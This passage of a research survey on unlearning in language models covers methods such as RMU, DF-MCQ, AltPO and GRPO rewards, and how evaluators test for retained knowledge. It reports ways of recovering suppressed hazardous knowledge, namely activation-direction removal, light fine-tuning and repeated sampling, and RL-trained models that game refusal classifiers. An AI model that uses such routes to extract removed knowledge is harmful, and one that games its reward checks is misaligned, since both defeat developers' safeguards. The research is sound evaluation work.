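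But at least some of the knowledge was still there. When the experimenter removed a different direction, taken from the difference between the original and unlearned models on forget texts, the same checkpoint's score rose from 34.3% to 57.9%. The unlearning method had disrupted the model's handling of the topic separately from its refusals. RMU-style unlearning can therefore be as reversible as refusal training while working through a different mechanism.

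The experiment provides little evidence about the other methods. Some checkpoints wrote text too incoherent to measure refusal. Another, trained to say it doesn't know, complied with most harmful requests, so it had no ordinary refusals to remove. The direction that produces "I can't help with that" may also differ from the one that produces "I do not know".

The experimenter read a sample of the answers that changed after the second intervention. The model's explanation supported the correct option in only 40% to 47% of them. The rest contradicted themselves or gave the right letter without a reason. The sample was small and the work has not been peer reviewed, but the result is a reason not to treat all regained accuracy as regained knowledge.

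### Ignorance or confusion?

Sun and colleagues approach the problem through uncertainty. They use "obfuscation" to mean hiding a fact behind false ones, which differs from RMU's disruption of activations. Their running example is the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. Training a model on false biographies may make it give "Berlin" as his birthplace, but the link to Rantzau could survive and affect its answer when a question mentions the town.

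Their criterion is that the model should be as uncertain about a fact as one that trained without it:

$$H_\theta(Y \mid X, R; D) \approx H_\theta(Y \mid X, R; D \setminus F), \qquad H = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

Here $X$ is the person, $R$ the relation (such as "born in"), $Y$ the possible answers, $D$ the training data and $F$ the fact to be forgotten. The entropy $H$ is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and highest when it gives every answer equal probability. With five options the maximum is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. Obfuscation should leave the entropy too low, because it moves the probability onto a limited set of false answers.

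To test this, they tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model forget ten people, two at a time, and asked it open, yes-or-no and five-option questions about them. They compared their own method, DF-MCQ, with WHP+, which trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in.

DF-MCQ has the model write passages about the person and turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training then flattens the model's answers to these questions:

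$$L(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(c \mid X_i)\,\|\,\hat{P}(c)\big) + \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(c \mid X_j)\,\|\,P_0(c \mid X_j)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. In the first sum, $X_i$ is a question about the person, $c$ is an answer letter and $\hat{P}$ is the distribution that gives each letter the same probability. The second sum keeps answers about other people close to those of the original model, $P_0$. The method doesn't require the correct answers, because it evens out the probabilities whichever letter the model prefers.

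| | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Says "yes" to a true statement | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Says "yes" to a false statement | 48% | 100% | 66% |
| Five-option accuracy | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Five-option entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The false statements in the table are ones that the WHP+ training passages did not contain.

The five-option results support the distinction. WHP+ answered most open questions incorrectly but picked the right option much more often than the 20% expected by chance. For one pair of people, it scored 72%, higher than the original model's 49%. DF-MCQ scored close to chance.

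The yes-or-no results are less helpful. After WHP+, the model answered "yes" to every statement about the target, so its perfect score on true statements isn't evidence of remaining knowledge. After DF-MCQ, it still answered "yes" 12 percentage points more often to true statements than to false ones. That gap could reflect some remaining knowledge, a hint from the person's name, or noise, since there were only 23 true statements.

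DF-MCQ's success is also partly built into the experiment, because the method trains the model to give flat multiple-choice answers and is then tested on whether those answers are flat. The researchers also adjusted the learning rate until the model said it had no information, so they partly selected for the high refusal rate. A flat distribution may also go further than their own criterion requires, since a model that had never read about Wattenbach could still guess a German-speaking town from his name.

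The DF-MCQ study didn't try to bring the knowledge back with further training or other changes to the weights. It used LoRA, so discarding the add-on would restore the original model. A developer who merges the add-on into the weights can no longer simply discard it, but it would take a separate test to tell whether the knowledge is gone. DF-MCQ therefore shows that a model can act ignorant across several question formats, which is a stronger result than refusing to answer in one of them, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed.

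Sun and colleagues see no clear boundary between removing knowledge and suppressing it. They suggest that with enough false answers, deleting the original link would become easier for the model than memorizing all the alternatives. They consider this infeasible for open questions, which have too many possible answers.

### What should count as unlearning?

*Position* proposes using "machine unlearning" only for approximate equivalence to a model retrained without a specified forget set, and using other names for refusal, suppression and editing. Triantafillou and colleagues call that equivalence "untraining" and use "unlearning" to mean that the model loses the whole concept.

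If the forget set holds only a few of the documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, a model that still answers "Paris" can be a success under *Position*'s definition and a failure of unlearning for Triantafillou and colleagues. Both proposals identify the same confusion, but adopting both would give "unlearning" two opposed meanings. *Position* would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each has its own guarantee and standard of comparison. That seems more workable, since the word is already widely used for both.

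*SoK* classifies methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or suppress it. This helps when choosing a method, but one that aims at removal may only achieve suppression, and the survey itself concludes that gradient ascent and its variants mostly suppress knowledge. The attacks on Zephyr give the classification some support, because NPO (intended for removal) generally resisted them better than RMU (classed as suppression), but a comparison of two methods on one model is weak evidence.

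The survey also notes that no theory currently guarantees true removal of knowledge from a language model, and no test can conclusively verify it. It argues that suppression is enough for many commercial products if the model doesn't reproduce the target knowledge under expected use.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, go further and want to replace the retrained reference with a guarantee about outputs. Someone first specifies which outputs are acceptable. Let $a = 1$ for an acceptable output and $a = 0$ otherwise. Unlearning succeeds if

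$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}(a = 1) \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{\text{forget}}(a = 0) \ge \beta$$

Under this definition, the model has to behave acceptably on most retained inputs and fail on enough of the inputs to be forgotten. The same approach can also limit a particular harm directly, for instance by certifying that a system reveals private information in at most 1% of responses. A developer can meet the definition either by changing the weights or by adding a filter.

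One of their three arguments against retraining as the standard is that models with nearly identical weights can behave very differently. In five image classifiers, changing the weights by at most 2% reduced accuracy by between 12 and 82 percentage points. This is a good objection to measuring success by the distance between two models' weights, but it doesn't work against the formal definition they quote. That definition applies to every collection of possible models, including the collection of all models that leak a given fact. If retraining produces a leaking model 1% of the time, certified unlearning can do so at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 1\% + \delta$ of the time.

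Their other two arguments are stronger. A company could forge a training record that appears to prove it never used someone's data, whereas an outsider can check a claim about outputs by testing the model. A retrained model may also still produce content people wanted removed. For example, they got recognizable pictures of SpongeBob from an image generator whose training images were supposed to be openly licensed. *Position* accepts that retrained models can do this but replies that preventing it is a matter of policy rather than unlearning, so the two papers disagree more about what counts as unlearning than about what models do.

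The weakness of output control is that its statistical guarantees generally assume users will ask questions like those in the test sample, which a determined user won't do. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and point to methods for handling such shifts in the questions. But a guarantee based on ordinary questions would not have covered the optimized text that got past RMU. Even when a bound is valid, repeated attempts can make a leak likely. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of revealing an address, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts reveals it is about 63%.

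### Where suppression would be enough

In a closed service, the company keeps the weights and users can only send inputs. Suppression could be enough there if the aim is to stop people from seeing the information. The company can combine refusal training with a filter, watch for repeated attempts to get around them, and update both when someone succeeds. It still needs to test against determined users and accept that a theft of the weights would expose any information left in them.

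Relying on suppression is much less safe when customers can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on ten examples without hazardous content undid most of RMU's protection, so checking customers' data for dangerous material might not catch the problem. A company could test each model again after fine-tuning and filter its outputs, but it can't assume that the suppression has survived.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filter, fine-tune the model or alter its activations, and the developer can't recall the copies. Suppression may still be adequate if the developer only wants to stop casual users from running into a celebrity's home address, but it is a poor safeguard against someone who wants hazardous knowledge and has the skill to look for it. *SoK* gives filtering harmful knowledge as an example of where suppression may suffice, which is reasonable for a closed service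 but hard to defend for open weights.

Someone who makes a legal deletion request may object to the use of their data as well as to what the model reveals. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy data-protection law, and they leave protecting the weights to separate research. A company could therefore run a closed service that never reveals a person's data and still not have met the request.

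## What should a model say about something it has been made to forget?

However unlearning changes the weights, users will still ask about the forgotten topic, and the model has to output something. One of the invented authors in TOFU is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. Suppose a developer has made a model forget this author, and a user asks what the father did for a living. The table compares five possible answers.

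| Answer | Target it serves | Honesty | Usefulness | False claims, if the person were real | Gives away the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention: "I don't know." | Inability to produce | True only if the fact is gone | Low, but the user knows to look elsewhere | None | Only if the model guesses about other unfamiliar people |
| Refusal: "I can't share details about people's families." | Inability to produce | Honest if the model applies the rule to everyone | Low, and may block harmless questions | None | Yes |
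| Plausible wrong answer: "Hsiao's father was a pharmacist." | Never-learned behaviour | False | Misleads the user | Yes | Hardly |
| Generic substitute: "Many novelists draw on their parents' work." | Inability to produce | True but evasive | Some background | Few | If it happens with only one author |
| Noise: "The The father answer answer" | Inability to produce | Makes no claim | None | None | Yes |

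None of these answers provides resistance to elicitation or relearning, because both depend on what is left in the weights.

Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what should replace the original answer. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the replacement in advance. Another language model writes a safe response to every question in the forget set, and training raises the probability of that response while lowering the original's. For the question about Hsiao's father, the response explains that family information is private, then declines to answer and offers to discuss literary themes.

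This makes the output predictable, but the stated reason isn't quite true. TOFU also has questions about the parents of authors in the retain set, and the model is supposed to keep answering those.

### Generic labels in "Who's Harry Potter"

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt to choose what a model should say in place of what it forgets. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to forget the Harry Potter novels. For every token in the books, they estimated what a model never trained on them would have predicted.

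Simply lowering the probability of the real next token doesn't achieve this. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages the model's grasp of introductions. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", penalizing "Ron" leaves "Hermione" as the most likely answer. Their method builds a substitute label for each token instead:

1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them, about 3 million tokens in all. This reinforced copy brings up Harry Potter with little or no prompting. If a token's score rises in the copy, the books are probably the reason.
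2. GPT-4 went through passages and listed distinctive expressions with ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries.
3. They put the replacements into the text and ran the original model on it, to see what it would predict in a story about Jon at the Mystic Academy.
4. They combined the two sources of information at each position and took the highest-scoring token as the label:

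$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

5. They fine-tuned the original model to predict these labels after the original text, with the real names still in it.

Each $v$ is a list of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and $\alpha$ was set to 5. The formula starts from the predictions for the translated text and lowers the score of any token to which the reinforced copy gives a higher score.

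The last step keeps the real names because the aim is to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. A model that had only learned to call him Jon would still know the whole story. But the method can teach the model contradictions, such as a boy called Harry who introduces himself as Jon. To limit these, Eldan and Russinovich left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the probability of replacements that had already appeared.

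The final fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. Afterwards, the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero, and the model described Harry's best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". A familiarity score based on 300 prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while performance on general benchmarks dropped only slightly.

Some of the new answers were false. The model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. When asked for famous fictional schools, it named a "Hogwarts School for Magic" and attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist who wrote no such series. Readers can't always tell which names are invented. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a short paper that calls the removal "harder than reported", admits that its author mistook the real novelist Jasper Fforde for a hallucination.

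Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the unlearned model kept much of the knowledge. They point out that the familiarity score mainly measures the use of Harry Potter terms, which the training specifically teaches the model to avoid. Although the model had stopped writing in the style of the books, it did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions about them. The researchers could also read the right answers to easy two-option questions from its activations as accurately as from the original's. But the model had lost some familiarity with English mythology and with the making of the Harry Potter films.

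### Training on plausible wrong answers

One likely reason for the remaining knowledge is that the method teaches new continuations without directly penalizing the old ones. Alternate preference optimization (AltPO) does both. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, show the model each question in the forget set with its answer and ask for a plausible alternative that changes the facts. They collect five alternatives per question and train on

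$$L_{\text{AltPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{p_0(y_a \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right) + w\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $y$ is the original answer, $y_a$ an alternative, $p_0$ the original model, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the alternative becomes more likely than it was before training, or the original answer less likely. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, with weight $w$.

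They compared AltPO with NPO and with preference training towards "I don't know", using a Llama 2 model that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. The first two columns below are p-values from tests of whether the unlearned model differs from the retrained one, so a value under 0.05 counts as a failure. The third is GPT-4o mini's rating of whether the answers are sensible and consistent with the question, where 1 is best.

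| Method | Preference for true over altered answers | Amount of gibberish | Sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.68 | $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.0 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The first column is TOFU's standard measure of forgetting. NPO passes it comfortably even though most of its answers make no sense, because the measure uses only the probabilities the model assigns to prepared sentences, not the text it writes. In an ablation in the same paper, NPO gets a higher score for sensible answers, 0.52, but that is still well below AltPO's.

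Mekala and colleagues also trained on the alternatives without training the model to make the original answer less likely, an approach they consider close to Eldan and Russinovich's. The p-value in the first column fell to about $10^{-15}$. Training on new answers alone evidently left the model with a strong preference for the old ones.

AltPO's fluent answers are still false. With one alternative per question, the model gave its responses an average probability of 0.87, so a user would have had little warning that they were false. With ten alternatives, the average fell to 0.65. The researchers suggest filtering out low-confidence answers before users see them, which would turn some errors into abstentions.

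The retrained model was more confident than either version, at 0.89, although it had never seen these authors. It had been fine-tuned on questions about 180 other authors, and every question had a definite answer, so it probably learned to answer any question of that kind. An evaluator who treats this model as the ideal therefore rewards confidently made-up answers.

### Should the output be random?

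At the opposite extreme, *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model should have no preferred answer on the forgotten topic. Its lay summary describes the goal as a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary at each position, like picking words from a dictionary at random.

Their measure is the free energy of the logits $z_v$, where $v$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. With its temperature setting at 1, it is

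$$E = -\log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}$$

They treat low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer, and high energy as a sign that it lacks one. Training penalizes the model when a forget text's energy is below an upper boundary or a retain text's energy is above a lower boundary. Both boundaries come from the original model's logits.

To keep users from seeing random words, the system replaces a response with a refusal from a set of templates when the response's energy exceeds a threshold. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, this check detected all the questions about forgotten TOFU authors, with and without jailbreaks.

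After "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father worked as a", a model that had never learned the topic would still predict an occupation rather than give every token equal probability. If it spread its probability evenly over 200 occupations, the entropy would be $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has an entropy of about 11.8 and makes a comma as likely as "teacher". A model that had never learned the topic would also sometimes produce "engineer". Flattening the answers to multiple-choice questions, as Sun and colleagues do, is much less drastic because it doesn't affect the model's grammar.

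The energy measure also doesn't fully match the stated goal, because adding the same number to every logit changes the free energy but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In principle, a model could therefore satisfy the energy condition and still prefer the right answer, so high energy alone doesn't establish ignorance. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the true answers became much harder to get out of the model.

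Distinguishable Deletion works better as a way to trigger refusals than as a description of what it means for a model not to know something. However, anyone who has the weights can skip the replacement step, as they could with any filter.

### Noise, and what it gives away

RMU produces noise as a by-product of disrupting the model's activations on hazardous text. The research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* gives two examples from the Zephyr model. Asked about influenza, the original model answered fluently, while the RMU model wrote "The" followed by blank lines. Asked about cybersecurity, the RMU model wrote a string of unconnected words.

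The note traces the incoherence to a large vector that the model adds to its activations from the eighth layer on. When the researchers stopped the model from adding to its activations in that direction, it became coherent again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on biosecurity and 45% on cybersecurity. But some of its coherent answers were misleading. On the influenza question, it denied a fact that the original model had stated correctly.

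An outsider can also tell from noise that someone has altered the model, and an attacker could use that to choose which models to attack. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary answers reveal it too. They took four chat models, each in its original form and after unlearning on WMDP, and collected responses to hazardous and harmless questions. They converted the responses into vectors with a text encoder and trained a small classifier to identify which version had written each one. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new questions for the RMU models. Guessing would score 50%.

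| Model | Hazardous questions (WMDP) | General questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 91% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 77% |
| Yi 34B | 94% | 96% |

The classifier easily detected RMU from answers on the topic it targets. On general questions, it could barely detect RMU in the smallest model but easily detected it in the largest. It detected NPO in Zephyr with 99% to 100% accuracy on every kind of question, because NPO had also degraded the model's answers to ordinary questions.

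The classifier identified each of the four RMU models more than 98% of the time when it had access to the activations just before the final output. It didn't always transfer to other models. A classifier trained on Llama's activations scored between 49% and 58% on the other three, while classifiers trained on the others' activations scored at least 75%. Chen and colleagues also tried to identify which questions belonged to the forgotten domain, and were right more than 70% of the time.

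These figures come from comparing each unlearned model with its own original. A model retrained without the hazardous texts would differ from the original too, so some detectability is unavoidable. To find out whether unlearning leaves a distinctive trace, researchers would have to test whether the classifier can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Mekala and colleagues make that comparison for one feature of the text, whether it is gibberish, and AltPO passed their test.

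### When a good score hides evasion

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct way to choose the model's answer, because the developer can score whole responses. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

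so it counts only in comparison with the others in its group. One aim of research on this approach is to find rewards that work faster. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) reports up to three times faster forgetting on RWKU with rewards that distinguish degrees of failure.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, asked what behaviour the rewards produce. They trained Qwen2.5 models to forget ten famous people from RWKU, including Serena Williams and Karl Marx, under four reward designs:

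- Word list: 1 if the response contains none of the listed terms about the person, otherwise 0.
- Word list without refusals: the same check, with most of the reward depending on whether a classifier thinks the response is not a refusal.
- Judge: a language model gives full marks for useful information on the broader topic that reveals nothing about the person. Refusals and leaks get nothing.
- Refusal: the classifier's estimate that the response is a refusal.

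A separate language model then labelled answers to questions kept out of training. These are the median rates across the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Useful on the broader topic | Leaks the person's information | Refuses or avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Word list without refusals | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Judge | 98% | 2% | 83% |
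| Refusal | 7% | 0% | 100% |

All four rewards improved the forget score on RWKU, where lower is better. The refusal reward lowered it by 0.26 and the word list without refusals by 0.22, so the benchmark barely distinguished a model that refused everything from one that leaked in almost half of its answers. In the two smallest models, the plain word list led to refusal or avoidance in at least 98% of answers. The reward did not explicitly encourage either, but a model can easily avoid forbidden words by saying nothing of substance.

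The models also exploited the refusal classifier. Some models rewarded for not refusing produced boilerplate about AI policy, which the classifier counted as an answer. Some 7-billion-parameter models rewarded for refusing wrote short fragments about the person that the classifier wrongly labelled as refusals.

The judge reward gave the best results, but it relied on a preliminary round of supervised training on broad-topic answers. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces occasionally, and the original models almost always answered with facts about the person. Without the preliminary round, training with the judge reward worked for only one of the ten people in the 3-billion-parameter model and for none in the largest model.

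It's also debatable whether the judge rewarded the right thing. The examples for the preliminary round directed the model to move to a neighbouring subject without refusing or mentioning the person. Such an answer avoids the question, which is consistent with the high avoidance rate, but someone who asks about Serena Williams's career and gets a paragraph on the history of tennis may assume the model misunderstood. Adding a sentence to say that the model can't answer the question would fix this, but the reward as designed might penalize that sentence.

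### Abstaining or imitating ignorance

Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or behave like a model that was retrained without the data and makes things up. The case for imitating the retrained model is that it follows the classical definition of unlearning, gives evaluators a reference to test against, and avoids drawing attention to what the developer removed.

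How a model responds to an unfamiliar name depends on how its developer trained it. TOFU's reference model invents answers. A chat model trained to admit ignorance would say that it has no information about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so imitating it would produce the same response as abstaining. For facts about obscure people, much of the apparent conflict between imitation and abstention comes from using a reference model that invents answers.

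Bluffing is especially hard to defend when the question is about a real person. If someone asks a company to delete their home address, a model that gives out a false one does little to help them and could harm whoever lives there. The regulation behind many deletion requests also requires personal data to be accurate.

Abstention avoids this, but it can reveal the request if the model treats forgotten people differently from unknown ones. A developer could check by asking about both forgotten and invented people and comparing how often the model abstains and in what words. Even consistent abstention won't hide the request when the person is very famous. Nobody would believe that a model able to discuss Friedrich Engels at length has never encountered Karl Marx, so openly stating the restriction is more honest in such cases.

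An open refusal also makes sense for hazardous topics. The developer usually has no reason to hide that the topic is restricted, and a fluent wrong answer about laboratory safety could hurt someone with a legitimate question. A model can more freely give a generic response when continuing a story, because the continuation makes no claim about the world, but its answer to a question about a real novel can still be false, as the misattributed school shows.

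Training a model to abstain makes remaining knowledge harder to detect, so evaluators should test for that knowledge before the developer adds the chosen response, or with any replacement step switched off.

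## Which measurements show whether a model still holds the knowledge?

Tests for remaining knowledge differ in how much the model has to do. The least demanding ones measure the probability the model assigns to a prewritten answer. Others have the model choose among options, write one answer, or write a hundred answers. Probes use the model's internal activations instead of its output. Any of these tests can miss knowledge the model still has, or count a lucky guess or a good grasp of grammar as knowledge.

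### The probability of the correct answer

An evaluator can put the true answer after the question and read how probable the model finds it. Long answers have tiny probabilities, because every token multiplies in another factor below 1, so Maini and colleagues use a normalized value in TOFU:

$$\bar p_\theta(a \mid q) = p_\theta(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $|a|$ its number of tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities.

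Most tokens in a sentence carry no part of the fact. In "Edda Lorne was born in Tartu", with each word counted as one token, a model might give the first five words a probability of 0.9 each and "Tartu" only 0.01. The normalized probability is still 0.43. The same sentence with "Riga" also scores 0.43 if the model gives "Riga" 0.01. The score mostly reflects the model's grasp of biographical sentences, but an evaluator could easily mistake it for a sign that the model partly remembers the fact. Scoring only the token "Tartu" avoids this.

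The measure misses knowledge that the model expresses in different words. On questions from the forget set, *TULIP* (2026) compares several methods, including NPO, its simplified variant SimNPO, and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term. With all three, the model sometimes changed the format of its answer but still gave the information. These methods lower the probability of the original answer's tokens, so a model that starts with a different word can still reach the fact.

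Averaging over questions also hides knowledge. Suppose one model gives two true answers a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.25. Both have an average loss of about 0.7, but the second model has kept one of the facts intact. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, show the same problem in a small network that had to forget one class of handwritten digits. They matched the loss on the forgotten class to that of a retrained network, but the networks produced by different unlearning methods still differed widely in how often they recognized the class and in how far their outputs were from the retrained network's.

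### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's truth ratio deals with the grammar problem by comparing the true answer with false ones of the same form. Each question comes with a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of altered answers, which keep the sentence and change the fact:

$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \bar p_\theta(a' \mid q)}{\bar p_\theta(\tilde a \mid q)}$$

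Suppose the altered answers have an average probability of 0.08. A model that knows the fact gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.32, so the ratio is 0.25. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase's probability to 0.08 without changing the others, the ratio rises to 1, and the model no longer favours the true answer. If the paraphrase's probability falls further, to 0.02, the ratio is 4. A model that never learned the fact would seldom favour the false answers so strongly.

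A ratio near 1 can also come from a model that assigns the same low probability to every sentence on the topic, even if its weights still hold the knowledge. A ratio below 1 can come from a good guess. For example, a model that was never trained on text about the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa could still assign Taipei a higher probability than Lima as the author's birthplace.

Maini and colleagues therefore set no fixed target for the ratio and compare it with the retrained reference. They compute $R$ for every question in the forget set, once with each model, and apply the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F(r)$ be the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$. The test finds the largest gap between the two models' curves:

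$$D = \sup_r \big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\big|$$

It then converts $D$ into a p-value, called the forget quality, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. High values count as good, and values below 0.05 usually count as failures.

The larger the forget set, the smaller the gap needed to fail the test. The p-value drops below 0.05 when $D$ exceeds roughly 0.30 for the 40 questions about two authors, or roughly 0.10 for the 400 questions about 20 authors. A method can therefore pass on two authors and fail on 20 even if $D$ has not increased.

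Even with 400 questions, the test can miss retained knowledge. If a model still knows the answers to 30 of them and matches the retrained model exactly on the other 370, the curves can differ by at most 30/400, or 0.075. A gap of that size gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the model would pass even if those 30 answers were someone's medical records. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. An evaluator who wants evidence of similarity would have to set a largest acceptable gap beforehand and show that the true gap is smaller.

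The test also compares the two sets of ratios as wholes, not question by question. It doesn't evaluate the text the model writes, which is how a model unlearned with NPO could pass while writing gibberish.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

The usual way to score a four-option question, which Łucki and colleagues also used, is to treat the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. But a model can know the answer and fail to connect it to a letter. If unlearning leaves it answering "A" to every question, it scores about 25% whatever it knows. Shuffling the order of the options shows whether the model chooses an option by its text or by its letter.

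Scores far below 25% can reveal knowledge. On 400 questions, a model that guesses at random gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 8.7$$

A score of 10%, or 40 right answers, is 60 answers below the average for random guessing, a gap of nearly seven standard deviations. Guessing would almost never produce a score that low, so the model must be using some information about the answers.

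The information a model needs to score below chance is usually knowledge of the topic, but surface clues can account for part of it. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, the longest option is right 46% of the time, so a model that always avoids the longest option and guesses among the rest would score about 18% with no knowledge of biology. A score of 10% is still about four standard deviations below that. The evaluator can look for stronger surface clues before concluding that the model knows the answers. If the model does avoid the right option, it should often give that option the lowest probability of the four. Someone who noticed this could recover the knowledge by picking the option with the lowest probability.

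Multiple-choice tests can also overstate knowledge. The wording of the options can give answers away, and a model that recognizes a right answer may be unable to explain or use it.

### Free answers, word overlap and judges

A model that writes its own answer has to retrieve the fact without seeing it in a list of options. The easiest way to score the answer is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and favours false answers when they repeat the question. It also gives no credit to a true answer that shares no words with the reference answer. For example, "She comes from Estonia's oldest university city" identifies Tartu but scores zero against "Edda Lorne was born in Tartu".

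The score also has to be high enough before unlearning for a drop to be informative. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a ROUGE-L between 0.06 and 0.11 on three concepts beforehand. Gradient ascent lowered it to zero, a drop of at most 0.11. After NPO, it was slightly higher than before on two of the concepts. A low score after unlearning is very weak evidence of forgetting when the original model scored only 0.06.

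A judge is a second model that reads the answer and decides whether it contains the fact. It can recognize a paraphrase, but it makes mistakes of its own. If it catches a share $s$ of real leaks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean answers, then an observed leak rate $o$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$r = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

If $s$ is 90%, $f$ is 3% and the observed rate is 5%, the true rate is about 2.3%. Evaluators can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people label a sample of the answers. Without this check, the difference between a 2% and a 5% leak rate may come from using different judges.

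The most direct comparison of multiple-choice tests with open answers comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They applied twelve unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the biosecurity part of WMDP. They scored open answers by entailment, which checks whether an answer's content agrees with the original model's answer. They also put a few worked examples in the prompt so that a model wouldn't fail only for using the wrong format.

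RMU and NPO models with the same multiple-choice accuracy could have very different entailment scores. On one question that the paper examines, both models chose the same wrong option, which counts as successful unlearning on WMDP. But both produced nonsense when they had to write an answer, so their ability to answer was broken in a way that the multiple-choice result didn't show.

The multiple-choice test erred in the opposite direction for methods that train a model to refuse. These methods looked weak on it because their training doesn't teach the model to pick a wrong letter. Their results varied much more on open answers, where preference training towards refusals did best among these methods. But a refusal gets a low entailment score whether or not the model knows the answer, so the better result doesn't show that the model lost any knowledge.

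Fan and colleagues found a similar gap in tests of what the models should keep. RMU and NPO had similar results on general multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse at following instructions and writing out solutions to arithmetic word problems. A low score for NPO on open biosecurity questions could therefore mean that the model has lost its knowledge of the topic or that it has become bad at writing answers. Asking it harmless questions in the same format would help to distinguish the two.

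One weakness of the entailment score is that it treats the original model's response as the correct answer. If the original model was wrong about a question, an unlearned model counts as knowing the answer when it repeats the mistake, but not when it answers correctly.

### Repeated sampling

Most evaluations collect one answer per question by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Chat services usually draw tokens at random, roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model is asked what Hsiao's father did for a living, and gives "pharmacist" a probability of 31% and "engineer", the true answer, 30%. Greedy decoding produces "pharmacist" every time, but when tokens are sampled, a user who asks ten times has a 97% chance of seeing "engineer" at least once.

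Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for this in *Leak@k*. They draw $k$ answers to each question, score each for how much it reveals, and take the expected value of the highest score. If an answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability $p$, this comes to

$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model reveals the targeted knowledge in 2% of its samples, the chance of at least one leak is 0.02 with one sample (leak@1) and about 0.87 with 100 (leak@100). On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, nearly all the tested methods leaked under repeated sampling, including in cases where unlearning had appeared successful under greedy decoding.

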